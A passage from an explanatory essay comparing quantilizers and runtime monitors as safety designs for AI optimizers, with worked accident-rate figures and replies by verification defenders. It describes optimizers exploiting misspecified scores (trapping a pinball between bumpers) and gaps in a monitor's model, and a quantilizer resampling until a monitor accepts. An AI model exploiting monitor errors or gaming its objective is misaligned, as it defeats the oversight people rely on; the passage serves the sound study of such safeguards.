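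Carey proves that if hidden benefits can be unlimited but hidden losses cannot, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee. If both can be unlimited, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, argues that a fully general, autonomous task realistically falls into this second case, because actions can have complex effects far into the future. The theory therefore gives the weakest guarantees for general-purpose autonomous systems, which need them most.

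Quantilizers can also become riskier when they make repeated decisions. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row. If the employee takes each with probability 1 in 1,000, the disaster happens once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take each with probability 1 in 10, so it could cause the disaster once in 1,000 attempts, a million times as often. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and shows how to compute the policy efficiently, but only by assuming that costs are independent.

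Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an optimizer could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human players and did better than full optimizers in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theory favoured pinball, which was one of those two, so these results give little reason to expect the guarantee to predict practical performance.

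### How defenders of verification reply

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the environment model cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, allow for more outcomes than can actually occur. If a car's monitor allows for any braking deceleration between 4 and 8 m/s², an optimizer cannot exploit rain that cuts it to 4. An overly cautious model reduces performance but does not create a dangerous shortcut.

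This works well when engineers know which quantities are uncertain, but it does not help with a danger they never thought of. It could also be too restrictive for the office assistant, since a monitor that assumed any email might lead its reader to do anything would block every email.

Engineers can also use strong optimizers to find errors in the monitor's model before deployment. Carey notes that designers sometimes value an optimizer's unexpected solutions because they reveal errors in a physics model. Engineers could train a controller against the monitor's model in simulation, examine the plans that score suspiciously well and correct the model. This should find many of the errors that an optimizer could exploit, although people still have to recognize them as errors.

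Another reply is to include the chance of model error in the guarantee, as Dalrymple and colleagues do. But engineers cannot measure that chance while an employee is in charge and then apply the figure to an optimizer, because the situations the optimizer brings about may be the ones where the model is wrong.

Continuing to check the assistant during operation can limit the damage. If the company notices the first accident and shuts the assistant down, the optimizer causes one accident instead of 10,000. This helps a lot when the accident is a mistaken order of supplies, but it doesn't help when nobody can undo the harm.

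### Combining a monitor with a limited optimizer

A monitor and a quantilizer protect against different hazards. Suppose the employee makes a mistake that the monitor can recognize once in 1,000 decisions, and hits an unmodelled hazard once in a million. Both raise the score. Over 10,000 decisions, the expected numbers of accidents are:

| Design | Recognizable mistakes | Unmodelled hazards |
|---|---|---|
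| Employee, no monitor | 10 | 0.01 |
| Optimizer with monitor | 0 | Up to 10,000 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1), no monitor | Up to 100 | Up to 0.1 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.1) with monitor | 0 | Up to about 0.1 |

The order of filtering and ranking matters. If the monitor removes the forbidden actions before the quantilizer ranks the rest, the bound barely changes, because the monitor removes only 0.1% of what the employee would do. But the quantilizer could instead rank everything first and keep drawing from its top 10% until the monitor accepts an action. A monitor that rejects 99% of that group would leave only 0.1% of the employee's actions to choose from, and the quantilizer could then hit the unmodelled hazard up to ten times in 10,000 decisions. Using a fixed safe fallback after a rejection, instead of drawing again, avoids this.

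The combination also gives up one of runtime assurance's main advantages, that nobody has to trust the primary controller. The bound on unmodelled hazards holds only if the controller is a quantilizer, and a trained network may only approximate one, as Carey's did.

A short trusted program could restore part of that independence by drawing ten candidate actions from the base policy and letting an untrusted optimizer choose among them. The chance that the ten include the hazard is at most 10 in a million, so even a hostile optimizer could not choose it more often than that. However, people would still have to trust the base policy, which for a general-purpose assistant would probably be an unverified language model trained to imitate people.

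Handing work to an unrestricted optimizer must also be rare under the base policy. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer would avoid doing so if such delegation is very unusual in the base distribution. That was a reasonable assumption about office work in 2015, but employees now routinely hand tasks to AI systems, so designers would have to exclude this behaviour deliberately.

How much performance a quantilizer gives up depends on the task. With q = 0.1, its choice is on average better than 95% of what the employee would do. If the task is ordering supplies, the best possible choice is probably only slightly better than the quantilizer's. In drug design, nearly all the value may lie in one idea that the employee would almost never have, and the quantilizer would almost never choose it either.

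Designers could reduce this drawback by limiting the optimizer only where they doubt the environment model, and letting it search freely where they have tested the model well. But if their tests missed an error, the unrestricted optimizer could exploit it.
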